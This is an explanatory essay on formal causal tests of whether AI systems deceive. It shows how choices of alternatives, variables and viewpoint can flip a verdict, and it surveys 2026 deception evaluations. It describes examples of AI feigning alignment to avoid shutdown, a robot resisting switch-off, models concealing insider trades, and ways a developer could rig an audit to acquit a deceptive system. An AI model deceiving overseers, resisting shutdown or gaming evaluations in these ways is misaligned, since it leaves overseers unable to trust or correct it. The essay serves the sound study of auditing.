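# Choosing causal models to get a favourable verdict on AI deception, and how to prevent it

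## How a formal test decides whether an AI system deceived someone

On one standard philosophical account, a person deceives someone by intentionally causing them to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. A clerk who reads out the wrong train time in good faith has misled the traveller but not deceived them. Since 2018, a few computer scientists have tried to define this distinction mathematically for AI systems, which produce false statements for many reasons. Their definitions use a causal model, which consists of a set of variables, the values each can take, and equations for how each depends on the others. Applied to such a model of an episode, the definition gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the system deceived someone.

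The test computes its verdict mechanically from a causal model, but someone has to build that model by choosing which variables to include, what the system could have done instead and what it stood to gain. That person may have a stake in the verdict. A developer would want the system cleared, while an auditor or a critic may want it found deceptive. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), whose definition of intention underlies the later tests of deception, acknowledges that intention is "very much model dependent" and depends partly on the choice of variables. Anyone who runs or judges such a test therefore needs to know how the calculation works.

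### Causal models and causal games

The trolley problem is a convenient first example. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track where one person stands. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner model this with three variables. *A* is 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and 0 otherwise, *O*₁ is 1 if the five die, and *O*₂ is 1 if the one dies. A variable's range is the set of values it can take, which is {0, 1} for all three. The model also has two equations, *O*₁ = 1 − *A* and *O*₂ = *A*.

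*A*, *O*₁ and *O*₂ are endogenous variables, which means that the model determines their values. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Here, a single exogenous variable, representing the bystander's thoughts, determines whether the lever moves. Once the exogenous values are set, the equations determine all the others.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation. If *O*₂ is set to 0 while *A* stays at 1, the model describes a world in which the bystander pulls the lever and the person on the side track survives. That world need not be physically possible. It lets the modeller ask whether the bystander would still have pulled the lever, and every formal test of intention uses questions of this kind.

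Deception takes at least two parties, so the formal definitions of deception use causal games, which extend causal models to several agents. *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sorts the variables in a causal game into chance variables (the state of the world), decision variables (each belonging to one agent) and utility variables (each agent's payoffs). Arrows in a graph show which variables depend on which, and an arrow into a decision marks something the agent observes before deciding. In one of the paper's examples, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system observes whether the worker has a degree but not the worker's temperament. The graph therefore has no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision, and a lazy worker can gain from getting a degree because the system can't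 observe temperament directly.

The model has no equations for decision variables until each agent supplies them by choosing a policy, a rule that picks an action from what the agent observes. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. This adds a complication that single-agent models lack. An intervention can change what happens under the existing policies, and it can also give the agents reason to adopt new ones. The modeller has to specify which of these effects the question includes.

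### Belief, intention and deception

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defines each part of the philosophical account above only in terms of behaviour, to avoid attributing mental states to machines, which is contentious.

An agent believes a proposition φ if it acts as though it knows φ is true, and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. To check this, the modeller adds an arrow that lets the agent observe whether φ holds, works out what the agent would then do, and compares that with what it actually does. For example, a donor believes a fake charity is real if she gives to it just as she would to one she knew was real, and would have kept her money had she known it was fake. Philosophers call this acceptance, and some distinguish it from belief.

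An agent intends to influence a variable if influencing it was the reason for its decision, meaning that the agent would have decided otherwise if the effect had already been in place. The agent intends to bring about whichever of the variable's possible values is best for the agent.

A signaller *S* then deceives a target *T* about φ when three conditions hold:

1. *S* intends to bring about *T*'s decision.
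2. *T* believes φ, and φ is false.
3. *S* does not believe φ.

The first condition excludes accidents. For example, one submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield to another, but noise garbles the message and the second submarine forms a false belief that the first did not intend to cause. The third condition excludes honest mistakes, such as a tennis umpire who sees the ball as in, calls it in, and is wrong. The first condition concerns intent to influence what the target does, whereas the philosophical account concerns intent to influence what the target believes. These games have no separate variable for belief, so the definition can account for belief only through action.

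### The inequality behind "intended"

Most of the work falls on the word "intends". Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that an agent assigns probabilities to the ways things might be and utilities to the ways they might turn out, and that it picks the action with the highest expected utility (EU). Suppose it did *a*. The agent intended to affect a set of outcome variables *O* if *O* belongs to some set *O*′, possibly larger, for which

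EU(*a*) ≤ the highest EU(*a*′, with *O*′ held at the values *a* would give it), over all *a*′ in REF(*a*)

and no smaller part of *O*′ satisfies the same inequality.

The left side is what the agent expected from the action it took, *a*. The right side is what it would expect from the best alternative if it got the outcomes *O*′ anyway. If that alternative is at least as good, the agent had no reason to do *a* other than to secure *O*′. REF(*a*), the reference set, contains the alternatives the modeller compares with the actual choice.

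In the trolley example, if each death lowers the bystander's utility by 1, pulling the lever is worth −1. If *O*₁ is held at 0, the five survive regardless, and leaving the lever alone is worth 0. The inequality holds (−1 ≤ 0), so the bystander intended to affect the fate of the five. If *O*₂ is instead held at 1, the person on the side track dies regardless, and leaving the lever alone is worth −6 because all six die. The inequality fails, so that death was a side effect, which the bystander caused and foresaw but which was not part of the reason for acting.

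The clause about smaller sets, the minimality condition, is meant for agents with several motives. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where two relatives are having lunch, and he gains 50 from each death. If one death is certain anyway, he gets 50 by doing nothing and 100 by planting the bomb. Doing nothing is as good for him only when both deaths are certain. He would therefore intend neither death under a test that took one outcome at a time, but he intends both under the actual definition, since each belongs to the smallest set that removes his reason to act. If he gains 100 from the first death and nothing from the second, the first is sufficient alone, and the minimality condition excludes the second as a side effect.

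A further definition covers intending to bring about a particular value of a variable, rather than just intending to affect the variable. The agent must have thought the value possible, and no other value it thought possible can have higher expected utility. For example, a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death.

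The reference set is the least constrained part of the test. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let it be smaller than the full list of alternatives, for instance only "do nothing", because the full list gives odd answers in some cases. They admit that this could seem to invite "rather ad hoc choices", but argue that there are principled grounds for choosing a set, such as a natural default action or the course society regards as moral. They also accept that people may disagree about which model is right.

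### The war game

Ward and colleagues (2023) test their definition on a small game adapted from the economics of signalling. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The signaller knows which it is, but the target does not. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and then attacks or holds off. The signaller gains 2 if the target does not attack, and another 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target gains 1 for attacking a weak signaller or holding off against a strong one, and nothing otherwise.

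In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. The target has no reason to deviate, because a defending signaller is strong nine times in ten, so the target's expected payoff is 0.9 from holding off and 0.1 from attacking. The calculation for the signaller takes three rows, all derived arithmetically from the payoffs.

| Signaller's policy | Payoff if strong | Payoff if weak | Expected payoff |
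|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with "no attack" guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

An honest signaller retreats when it is weak, and the target then attacks, so always defending scores higher than honesty, 2.9 to 2.8. The bottom row shows the intervention, in which the target holds off whatever the signaller does. Honesty then scores 3.0, and 2.9 ≤ 3.0 satisfies the inequality. Minimality also holds, because the best alternative scores only 2.8 when nothing is guaranteed. The other two policies, always retreating and acting against type, score lower than honesty in either case. The signaller therefore always defends in order to stop the attack, which meets the first condition for deception.

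For the second condition, suppose the target could observe the signaller's type. It would attack a weak signaller and spare a strong one. In the actual game, it never attacks a signaller that defends, which is how it would behave if it knew the signaller was strong, but not if it knew the signaller was weak. By the definition, the target therefore always believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false one time in ten.

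The third condition holds because the signaller defends whatever its type. Its action therefore does not respond to the proposition "I am strong", and an agent whose action does not respond to a proposition does not believe it. By the same standard, a weak signaller does not believe that it is weak, even though it has observed this. This does not change the verdict, because the definition requires only that the signaller lack the false belief.

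So the weak signaller deceives the target and the strong one does not. The deception lowers the target's expected payoff to 0.9, from the 1.0 it would get with an honest signaller. The finding of intent depends on 2.9 being above 2.8 and no higher than 3.0. Both margins are only 0.1, so modest changes to the model can overturn the finding.

### Whose model: subjective and behavioural intent

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found a fault in the 2018 definition of intending to bring about an outcome. In their example, a recommender algorithm can show comedy, drama or something addictive, and earns reward when the user watches. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the algorithm the highest reward, though it can't make the user fall asleep. Because the 2018 definition picks out the best outcome the agent thinks possible,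 it implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. The definition therefore wrongly treats an outcome the algorithm can't influence as intended, and misses its actual aim of getting the user to watch.

The repaired definition ties each intended outcome to the settings in which the agent brings it about, where a setting assigns a value to every exogenous variable. Suppose an intervention fixes an outcome, possibly along with others, at the value policy π would produce, in a given setting and perhaps in others. An agent following π intentionally causes that outcome in the given setting if some policy in the reference set would then do at least as well as π. As before, no smaller set of variables may be enough, and the same now applies to the set of settings. The definition therefore excludes the case of the sleeping user, because guaranteeing an outcome that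 would have occurred under any policy changes nothing.

The 2024 definition covers a single decision-maker, so applying it to the war game means treating the target's rule as a fixed part of the environment. If "no attack" is guaranteed only when the signaller is weak, the honest policy earns 3.0. If it is guaranteed only when the signaller is strong, the honest policy still earns 2.8, because the target would have spared a strong defender anyway. The smallest sufficient set of settings is therefore "weak" alone, which means the signaller intentionally prevents the attack when it is weak. When it is strong, defending also prevents an attack, but unintentionally. The 2018 test of whether an agent intends to affect a variable gives one answer for the whole policy, so it cannot distinguish these two cases.

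Two results in the same paper limit what can count as intended. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision was an actual cause of that outcome in the model, and the outcome lies on a path of arrows from the decision to the agent's utility. Intermediate steps on such a path can also count as intended. For example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes.

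So far, the causal model has represented the agent's own view of the world and its own utilities. Ward and colleagues (2024) call intention defined this way subjective intention. Because an observer can't simply look up a real AI system's view of the world, they add a behavioural version, in which the model describes the environment as it actually is and needs no utilities. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. If it does, the system intended that outcome, subject again to minimality. In the war game, the observer would make it clear to the signaller that no attack will come, then see whether it starts to retreat when weak.

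The two versions agree under the strong assumptions that the system chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and departs from the reference policy only for a strict gain. When these assumptions fail, the behavioural test can attribute intent to anything that adapts, apparently including a thermostat that switches off when someone lights a fire.

Ward and colleagues tried the test on existing systems, including an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the far right. When earlier experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. (Checking every combination of outcomes, as minimality strictly requires, was infeasible.) Agents trained with coins in varied places changed course, so they did intend to get the coin.

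The other was GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which is evidence that it had intended to get him to seek help. In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints until the word came up, and it kept dropping them after an intervention in which the user said "apple".

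A third trial failed to give a clear verdict. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since its behaviour changed once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues offer two readings. The added sentence may have told the model what the instructions were for, which it had not picked up before, and then there was no intent. Or the model may already have had that information and the new wording made it favour caution over helpfulness, in which case it may have intended to teach him. The transcript does not show which reading is right. Adding a sentence to a prompt is a poor substitute for an intervention because it rarely changes just one thing, and the auditor who writes the sentence is making a modelling decision.

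### Definitions that leave out intent or belief

A year before their definition of deception, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) defined an incentive to deceive without mentioning belief or intention. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* compares the actual game with one in which the target can see the truth. In its main example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with human wishes or not. It can help people or refuse, and a human then decides whether to shut it down. The system gains 1 if it acts according to its type and loses 1 if it doesn't, and it gains 10 if it keeps running and loses 10 if it is shut down. In equilibrium it always helps and the human never shuts it down. If the human could see its type, he would shut it down whenever it was unaligned, and nothing it did would affect his decision. Under the definition, the system has an incentive to deceive because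 it influences the human only because he does not know its type, and he acts differently from how he would if he knew.

This definition covers more cases. In another example, a system deceives a human as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions, and a test that requires intent would not count this as deception. A third system denies a human access to information that the system itself does not have.

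The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) drops intent from its definition of deception but keeps belief. Drawing on the study of animal signals, it calls a signal deceptive when the receiver's belief differs from the sender's, the receiver's resulting action is rational given that belief, and the action brings the sender an actual or potential gain. The receiver's belief need not be false. A system that persuaded someone of something true, while mistakenly taking it to be false, could therefore count as deceptive under this definition but not under the 2023 one, which requires φ to be false. The weak signaller in the war game is a deceiver under this definition too, but the definitions can disagree about borderline conduct, so the choice of definition can decide a case before anyone has drawn a model.

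### How evaluators reach deception findings in 2026

Formal causal tests of deception are still rare. The researchers who proposed the definitions have applied them in their own experiments. Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt applied the definition of deception itself in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), while the 2024 trials on GPT-4 tested only intention, with a handful of prompts. Developers and evaluators mostly use other methods to reach their findings.

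Developers publish their findings in system cards alongside new models. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception, but that the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, more often following an operator's instructions to assert things it knew to be false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a honeypot evaluation, which gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, and examines the reasoning the model writes before answering for signs that it is thinking about how it will be graded. A note added on September 9 cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. For the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI piloted a way of estimating how often safety-relevant behaviours in general would occur in use, by taking anonymised conversations, having the new model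 write a new final reply, and labelling the results automatically. Such methods can find instances of a behaviour and estimate how often it occurs, but they do not by themselves show what a system would have done had the target's reaction been certain, which the intention inequality depends on.

Benchmarks come a little closer. *DecepEval* (2026) contains 1,532 test cases across 28 professional scenarios, each in a neutral version and one that adds an inducement such as pressure or an incentive. The inducements raised deception rates in the nine leading models it covers. Adding an inducement intervenes on the circumstances rather than the outcome, so the results show what makes deception more frequent but not what the deception was for. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an experiment with the party game Among Us, cites the causal-game definitions as background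 but measures deception by its effect on the game's outcome.

Some researchers have instead tested for something narrower. *Telling FIBS* (2026) looks for statements that a model believes to be false and explicitly excludes deceptive intent and true but misleading statements. Even this narrower test requires a working definition of what a model believes, and in some cases the transcript alone does not show what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that this is hard to determine because a change of context easily alters a language model's beliefs, and because models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

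In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that much of the field infers too much from outputs. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to announce an insider trade and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit to the trade. A quarter of the time, it will announce that it is going to trade and conceal the fact. A method that looks only at the transcript will label the program deceitful, although it does not select concealment for its effect on anyone. He argues that evidence of deceit must at least show a preference for the falsehood that depends on whether the falsehood is advantageous. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, whose internal parameters are public, he found deceptive-looking behaviour without the corresponding mechanism. In other trials, changing what the recipient knew did alter the model's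 preference for deceiving. This approach resembles the 2022 definition, which compares a target who can see the truth with one who cannot, though Shkolnikov does not compute a verdict on a causal game.

Testers still have discretion when they don't use a causal model. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) ran an audit at Microsoft of conversational deception, using a written rubric that leaves out intent. A simulated user held 120 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a second language model judged the transcripts. The share of conversations judged to comply with the rubric was 82% with GPT-5.5 itself as judge, 80% with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 95% with xAI's Grok 4.3. The GPT-5.5 and Opus judges had similar totals but disagreed about 26 of the 120 conversations. At least one of them flagged 36 conversations, and both flagged 10. The ranking of systems also changed with the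 judge. The GPT-5.5 judge put GPT-5.5 ahead of Opus 4.7, 82% to 64%, while the Opus judge put Opus ahead, 97% to 80%.

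## Which modelling choices change the verdict

Anyone who runs the test on a causal model must first make five choices: which alternatives to compare the system's policy with, which variables to include, how finely to divide their values, whose view of the world the model represents, and what counts as a change in behaviour. Each choice can change the verdict from deceptive to not deceptive or the reverse, sometimes without any factual error.

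Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, distinguish disagreements about a causal model's equations from disagreements about its variables. Once a modeller has chosen the variables, which equations are correct is a matter of fact that an experimenter can in principle check by intervening. But two modellers can accurately describe the same episode with different variables, and then no experiment will show which choice is right.

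Changing a model's numbers can affect the verdict much less than changing what the model contains. In the war game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9, and a developer might contest that figure. If the probability is *p*, always defending earns 2 + *p*, honesty earns 1 + 2*p*, and honesty with "no attack" guaranteed earns 3. These payoffs require *p* to be at least one half, because otherwise the target would attack defenders too. For every such *p* below 1, honesty earns less than always defending without the guarantee and more with it, so the finding of intent stands.

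### The alternatives

Always defending earns the signaller 2.9. If "no attack" were guaranteed, honesty would earn it 3.0, always retreating 2.1, and retreating when strong but defending when weak 2.0. The signaller counts as intending to prevent the attack if at least one alternative in the reference set would earn at least 2.9 under that guarantee, so the verdict depends on whether the set includes honesty.

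Suppose the developer's model considers only always defending and always retreating, on the ground that an army either holds a position or gives it up. The best alternative then earns 2.1 against 2.9, so the inequality fails and the verdict is an acquittal. Of the seven reference sets that the three alternatives can form, the four that include honesty lead to a conviction and the other three to an acquittal.

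Changing the reference set can remove a motive, as in an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when he could have had one that pays the same and pleases his parents. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3 and pleasing his parents 2, and working at either job subtracts 1, so his choice is worth 7. If the alternative is having no job, it would be worth 5 if he got the money anyway, 3 if his girlfriend were impressed anyway, and 8 if both were guaranteed. Only the last exceeds 7, so he intended both. If the alternative is the other job, which he might have been expected to take, it would be worth 9 if his girlfriend were impressed anyway, so he intended only to impress her. The money is no longer a reason because he would have earned it at either job.

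A developer could do the same with a chatbot that flatters its users. If the reference set contains only the policies of competing chatbots, and they all flatter too, then the system would have got the benefits of flattery anyway.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest two options for avoiding ad hoc choices, the natural default and the moral course. The natural default is hard to identify for a chatbot, because it could be a refusal, a non-committal reply or whatever a typical competitor would answer. The moral course is easier, since in a deception case it is presumably the honest one. Including it would have prevented the acquittal in the war game.

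They give an example in which the moral course is one of the alternatives. A man can save George, or he can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10, and subtracts 10.5 for ruined shoes and 1 for any rescue. He saves George, because that is worth 9 to him and saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5. Whether he intended to spare his shoes depends on the reference set, which is the set of alternatives his choice is compared with. If the only alternative is doing nothing, he intended only to save George. If the set also includes saving Tom and Jim, he intended to spare his shoes as well, because he would have chosen that option, then worth 19, had the shoes been guaranteed to stay clean. A critic who suspects a discreditable motive therefore has reason to add the option that the motive ruled out.

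Adding alternatives does not always help the critic. A longer list can only raise the right side of the inequality, so a smaller set of outcomes may satisfy it, and any outcome outside that set becomes a side effect. In another of their examples, a philanthropist pays for five schools and four clinics, worth 8 to him after overheads, rather than two schools and five clinics, worth 6. If the only alternative is doing nothing, he intended both the schools and the clinics. If the reference set also includes the other programme, guaranteeing five schools under that programme raises its value to 9. The schools are then a sufficient reason for his choice, and the clinics become a side effect even though he values them just as much.

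The modeller also decides which actions were available, and the 2018 definition does not treat an action as intended if the agent had no alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a person who acts with a gun to his head. If the modeller lists only what he did, he did not intend it, but if the list also includes sacrificing his life, he did. A developer could similarly argue that a chatbot under a strict instruction from its operator had only one available answer. An auditor can test part of this claim by checking whether the system ever gives the honest answer under that instruction, but no experiment can show which of the available answers the modeller should list.

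### Leaving a variable out

Suppose the signaller also earns 1.5 whenever it defends, perhaps because its commanders reward boldness. Always defending now earns 4.40, and honesty is still the best alternative. The value of honesty depends on what the modeller guarantees.

| Guaranteed outcome | Always defend | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.40 | 4.15 |
| No attack | 4.40 | 4.35 |
| Reward for defending | 4.40 | 4.30 |
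| Both | 4.40 | 4.50 |

If the reward has its own variable, the two guarantees are enough only together. The target's decision is then one of two joint reasons, like the two deaths in Louis's bomb plot, and the signaller intended it. If the modeller instead includes the reward in the signaller's utility, there is no separate reward variable to hold fixed. Only "no attack" can then be guaranteed, which leaves honesty 0.05 short, so the signaller did not intend to prevent the attack.

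Both models contain the same payoffs. The signaller would have defended even if no attack had been coming, as the developer can point out, and even if it had already secured the reward, as the critic can. An auditor can establish whether the reward exists, and can guarantee both the reward and the absence of an attack to see whether the signaller becomes honest. This test would at least prevent the developer from presenting the "no attack" trial as complete evidence, but it would not settle whether the reward should have its own variable.

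The size of the reward affects the verdict only in the folded model. With a reward of *r*, always defending earns 2.9 + *r*, and honesty with "no attack" guaranteed earns 3.0 + 0.9*r*, so once *r* exceeds 1, honesty earns less and the signaller no longer counts as intending to prevent the attack. With a separate variable, it counts as intending this whatever the reward. A developer who both sets the rewards and draws the causal model could therefore, in principle, get the system acquitted by raising its reward for deceptive conduct.

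The critic can reverse the earlier acquittal, in which always retreating was the only alternative, by giving the bonus for acting according to type its own variable. The acquittal relied on this bonus of 1, which a signaller that always defends collects whenever it is strong. Suppose the modeller guarantees both the bonus and "no attack" as they would be under always defending. Always retreating then earns 2.9, just enough to match always defending. Guaranteeing only the bonus brings it to 0.9, and guaranteeing only "no attack" brings it to 2.1, so both are joint reasons and the signaller is guilty again.

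The developer can also contest the conviction in the reward game by adding an honest alternative. Suppose the signaller could also have negotiated a truce, worth 2.95 to it and with no reward for defending. If the modeller guarantees the reward, the truce is worth 4.45, which is more than 4.40. The reward is now a sufficient reason for defending, and preventing the attack becomes a side effect. Perhaps surprisingly, the honest alternative counts in the signaller's favour, because it shows that the signaller did not need to deceive anyone to avoid an attack.

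Leaving out the signaller's type has a more drastic effect. The target's false belief is that the signaller is strong, and a model with no variable for strength cannot represent that proposition, so the second and third conditions for deception cannot be applied. The model also loses intent, because a signaller with no type to observe cannot follow the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. The only alternative to always defending is always retreating, which again gives 2.1 against 2.9.

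Halpern and Hitchcock describe the same problem for causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. A model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke counts both throws as causes, because it represents this case the same way as one where the rocks land together. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a model must contain some variable whose value differs between the rival accounts, such as which rock hit the intact bottle. A model of deception therefore needs at least a variable for the fact that the system allegedly misled someone about. A developer who omits this variable guarantees a verdict of no deception without stating anything false.

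### Merging and splitting variables

An assistant can give a user a false, flattering answer or a true one. The false answer satisfies the user with probability 0.9 and the true answer with probability 0.5, and the assistant gets a reward of 1 if the user is satisfied. It gives the false answer. Did it intend the user to believe something false? (The 2023 definition is about the user's decision, but this example uses belief because it is simpler.) Three models fit these figures.

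In the merged model, a single variable records whether the user both believed the answer and was satisfied with it. If the modeller fixes this variable at the value the false answer would give it, the true answer also earns 0.9. The assistant therefore intended this combined outcome, which includes the user's belief, so the verdict is that it deceived him.

In the parallel model, the answer affects belief and satisfaction separately, perhaps because users like the flattering answer's warm tone whether or not they believe it. If the belief is guaranteed, the true answer stays at 0.5, so the belief was a side effect and the assistant intended only the satisfaction. The verdict is therefore that the assistant did not deceive.

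In the chain model, the answer affects belief and belief affects satisfaction. Guaranteeing the belief raises the value of the true answer to 0.9. The assistant intended the belief as a means of satisfying the user, so the verdict is again deception.

An auditor can test whether the parallel model or the chain model is right by giving the false answer to users who already know the truth and will not believe it. If 90% of them are still satisfied, satisfaction does not depend on belief, whereas a drop to 50% would show that it does. The merged model cannot represent this experiment because it has no way to change belief separately from satisfaction. Halpern and Hitchcock object to a similar model of the broken bottle, in which one variable records whether Suzy's rock or Billy's hit it. That variable leaves out the possibilities that both rocks hit or neither did, and it rules out the separate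 interventions needed to show that Suzy's throw was the cause. An auditor who can change two outcomes separately in practice has a good reason to reject a model that merges them.

In many real cases, belief and tone would probably both matter. Suppose that guaranteeing the belief raises the true answer to 0.8, the warm tone raises it to 0.6, and both together raise it to 0.9. Belief then accounts for most of the assistant's gain. Even though every number comes from the experiment, the verdict still depends on whether the modeller makes tone a separate variable. If tone is separate, the two are joint reasons and the assistant intended the belief. If it isn't, 0.8 falls short of 0.9 and the belief counts as a side effect.

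Splitting a variable can also separate two events that would be hard to separate in any experiment. In the loop version of the trolley problem, the side track rejoins the main line before it reaches the five, so the trolley spares them only because it hits the person on the side track and stops. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first give the hit and the death separate variables, with the hit causing both the death and the stop. With one unit lost per death, pulling the lever is worth −1. If the hit would happen whether or not the bystander pulled the lever, leaving it alone would also be worth −1, so the bystander counts as having intended the hit. If only the death were guaranteed, leaving the lever alone would not stop the trolley and all six would die, so the death counts as a side effect.

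They then drop the variable for the hit and let the death itself stop the trolley. Guaranteeing the death now saves the five, so in this model the bystander intended the death. They suggest that this second model suits a bystander who cannot imagine hitting the person without killing him. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and courts have faced it too. A developer could similarly say that an assistant intended the user to "accept the answer" but not to "hold a false belief".

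In another of their examples, splitting a variable adds an intended outcome. A student studies, at a cost of 1, to get good grades worth 10, which lead to a job worth 10. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the grades alone are a sufficient reason to study, and the definition does not count the job as intended. Suppose the modeller adds a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, and moves the value of the grades to it. Now both the accomplishment and the job must be guaranteed before she has no reason to study, so the definition counts the job as intended. Her behaviour has not changed, and the added equation states only that she feels accomplished exactly when her grades are good.

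### How finely to cut the values

The war game gives the target two options, attack or hold off. In reality, an army that holds off can either stand down or keep its troops ready. Suppose staying ready is worth 0.95 to the target against a strong signaller and 0.6 against a weak one, while standing down is still worth 1 against a strong signaller and 0 against a weak one. Against a signaller that always defends, staying ready earns 0.915 on average and standing down earns 0.9, so the target stays ready. If it knew the signaller's strength, it would stand down against a strong one and attack a weak one.

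The 2023 definition requires a believer to act as though it knows the proposition is true. A model with three options (attack, stand down or stay ready) shows that the target does not act that way, so under the definition it has no false belief and was not deceived. A model that records only "attack" or "no attack" combines standing down and staying ready, so the target counts as fully convinced. Because people who are unsure tend to hedge, a developer can seek a finding of no deception by recording the target's conduct in more detail. Ward and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that treating belief as yes or no may be less precise than using a continuous measure. An auditor can observe whether the target hedged, but whether someone who hedges can still be deceived depends on what "deceived" means.

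Describing the system's own actions coarsely usually helps the developer. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner whose front door is stuck and opens only if he shoves it hard, while any push sets off the burglar alarm. A variable with two values, "hard shove" and "no hard shove", is enough to explain the door, but explaining the alarm requires a third value for a gentle push. Similarly, a variable that records only whether a chatbot answered or refused cannot represent a true answer as an alternative to a false one. The modeller has to compare the false answer with a refusal, and if refusals annoy users for unrelated reasons, the test may find no intent to mislead.

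The choice of threshold can also decide whether the disputed proposition is false. "The signaller is strong" is true or false only once someone has set a threshold for strength. If the signaller has 6,000 soldiers, a threshold of 5,000 makes the belief true and rules out deception, while a threshold of 8,000 makes it false, so deception remains possible. Counting the soldiers does not determine the threshold, so an auditor would have to take it from how the target understood the claim.

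### Whose model, and whose intent

In the game with the reward for defending, suppose that the reward has its own variable and that the signaller wrongly believes the target never attacks anyone. The signaller still always defends, because it expects 4.40 from defending and 4.35 from honesty. Guaranteeing only the reward raises the expected payoff of honesty to 4.50, so the reward fully explains the signaller's policy, and the signaller did not intend to influence the target. An observer who assumes that the signaller knows how the target behaves would use the earlier table and reach a verdict of deception.

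An experiment can distinguish a mistaken signaller from a well-informed one, at least in the game. If the auditor guarantees only the reward, the mistaken signaller becomes honest, while the well-informed one continues to defend because honesty is worth only 4.30 to it.

Judging intent by the system's own causal model does not always favour the developer. Suppose that in an assistant's model, flattery works because users believe it, when in fact they just like the tone. The false belief is then a side effect in the observer's model but the means in the assistant's, so the assistant intended it. Ward and colleagues (2024) illustrate how intent depends on the agent's own model with the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian and the uncle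 are different people, so he did not intentionally kill either, even though an accurate model would treat them as the same person. They conclude that an observer can infer a system's intent from a model only if that model matches the system's own.

That match is hard to verify for a language model because its beliefs shift so easily with context. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises this problem. A definition that leaves out intent, like the one in *AI Deception*, avoids it.

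A critic might want to use the view that the system should have had, instead of its actual view or the observer's. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner favour this for blame. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading its warning, they would judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read it. This is less convincing for intention, because a doctor who should have known that a drug was dangerous may be negligent, but he did not prescribe it in order to kill.

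The causal model also needs the system's utilities, which may differ from the goals stated in the prompt. Shkolnikov gave two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, the role of Alpha, a trading system that acts on a tip about a merger and later has to say whether it had inside information. In some versions, the prompt told Alpha to maximise quarterly returns. Under one wording of the question, this instruction made Gemma's preference for concealment 12 percentage points stronger when concealment protected the profits. When concealment forfeited the profits, the instruction still strengthened the preference by 3 points, whereas an auditor who had entered "maximise returns" as the utility would have predicted a decrease. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. The comparison was exploratory because some checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below standard.

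He also told the models that Alpha's gains were fictional and that the experiment scored their own performance separately, then made the two aims conflict. Both aims influenced the answers, but the model's own score had a larger effect than Alpha's gains, about 6 points compared with 1 for Gemma and 11 compared with 3 for Qwen. This result, also exploratory, suggests that a modeller who has to choose between the character's aims and the model's may get only a partial description either way.

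Some researchers would judge the designer's intent instead of the system's. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes four risk levels for research on deceptive algorithms and uses the causal-game definition of deception to decide which research they cover, but it assesses intent "at the design level". An outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture, and developers remain responsible even if they did not know that their algorithm deceives. The reference set then contains other designs rather than other answers, and the relevant utilities are the developers'.

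This could favour either side. It makes it harder for a developer to blame a system's obscure inner workings, but it could also clear a system that learned to deceive without anyone designing it to, the case that worries many safety researchers most.

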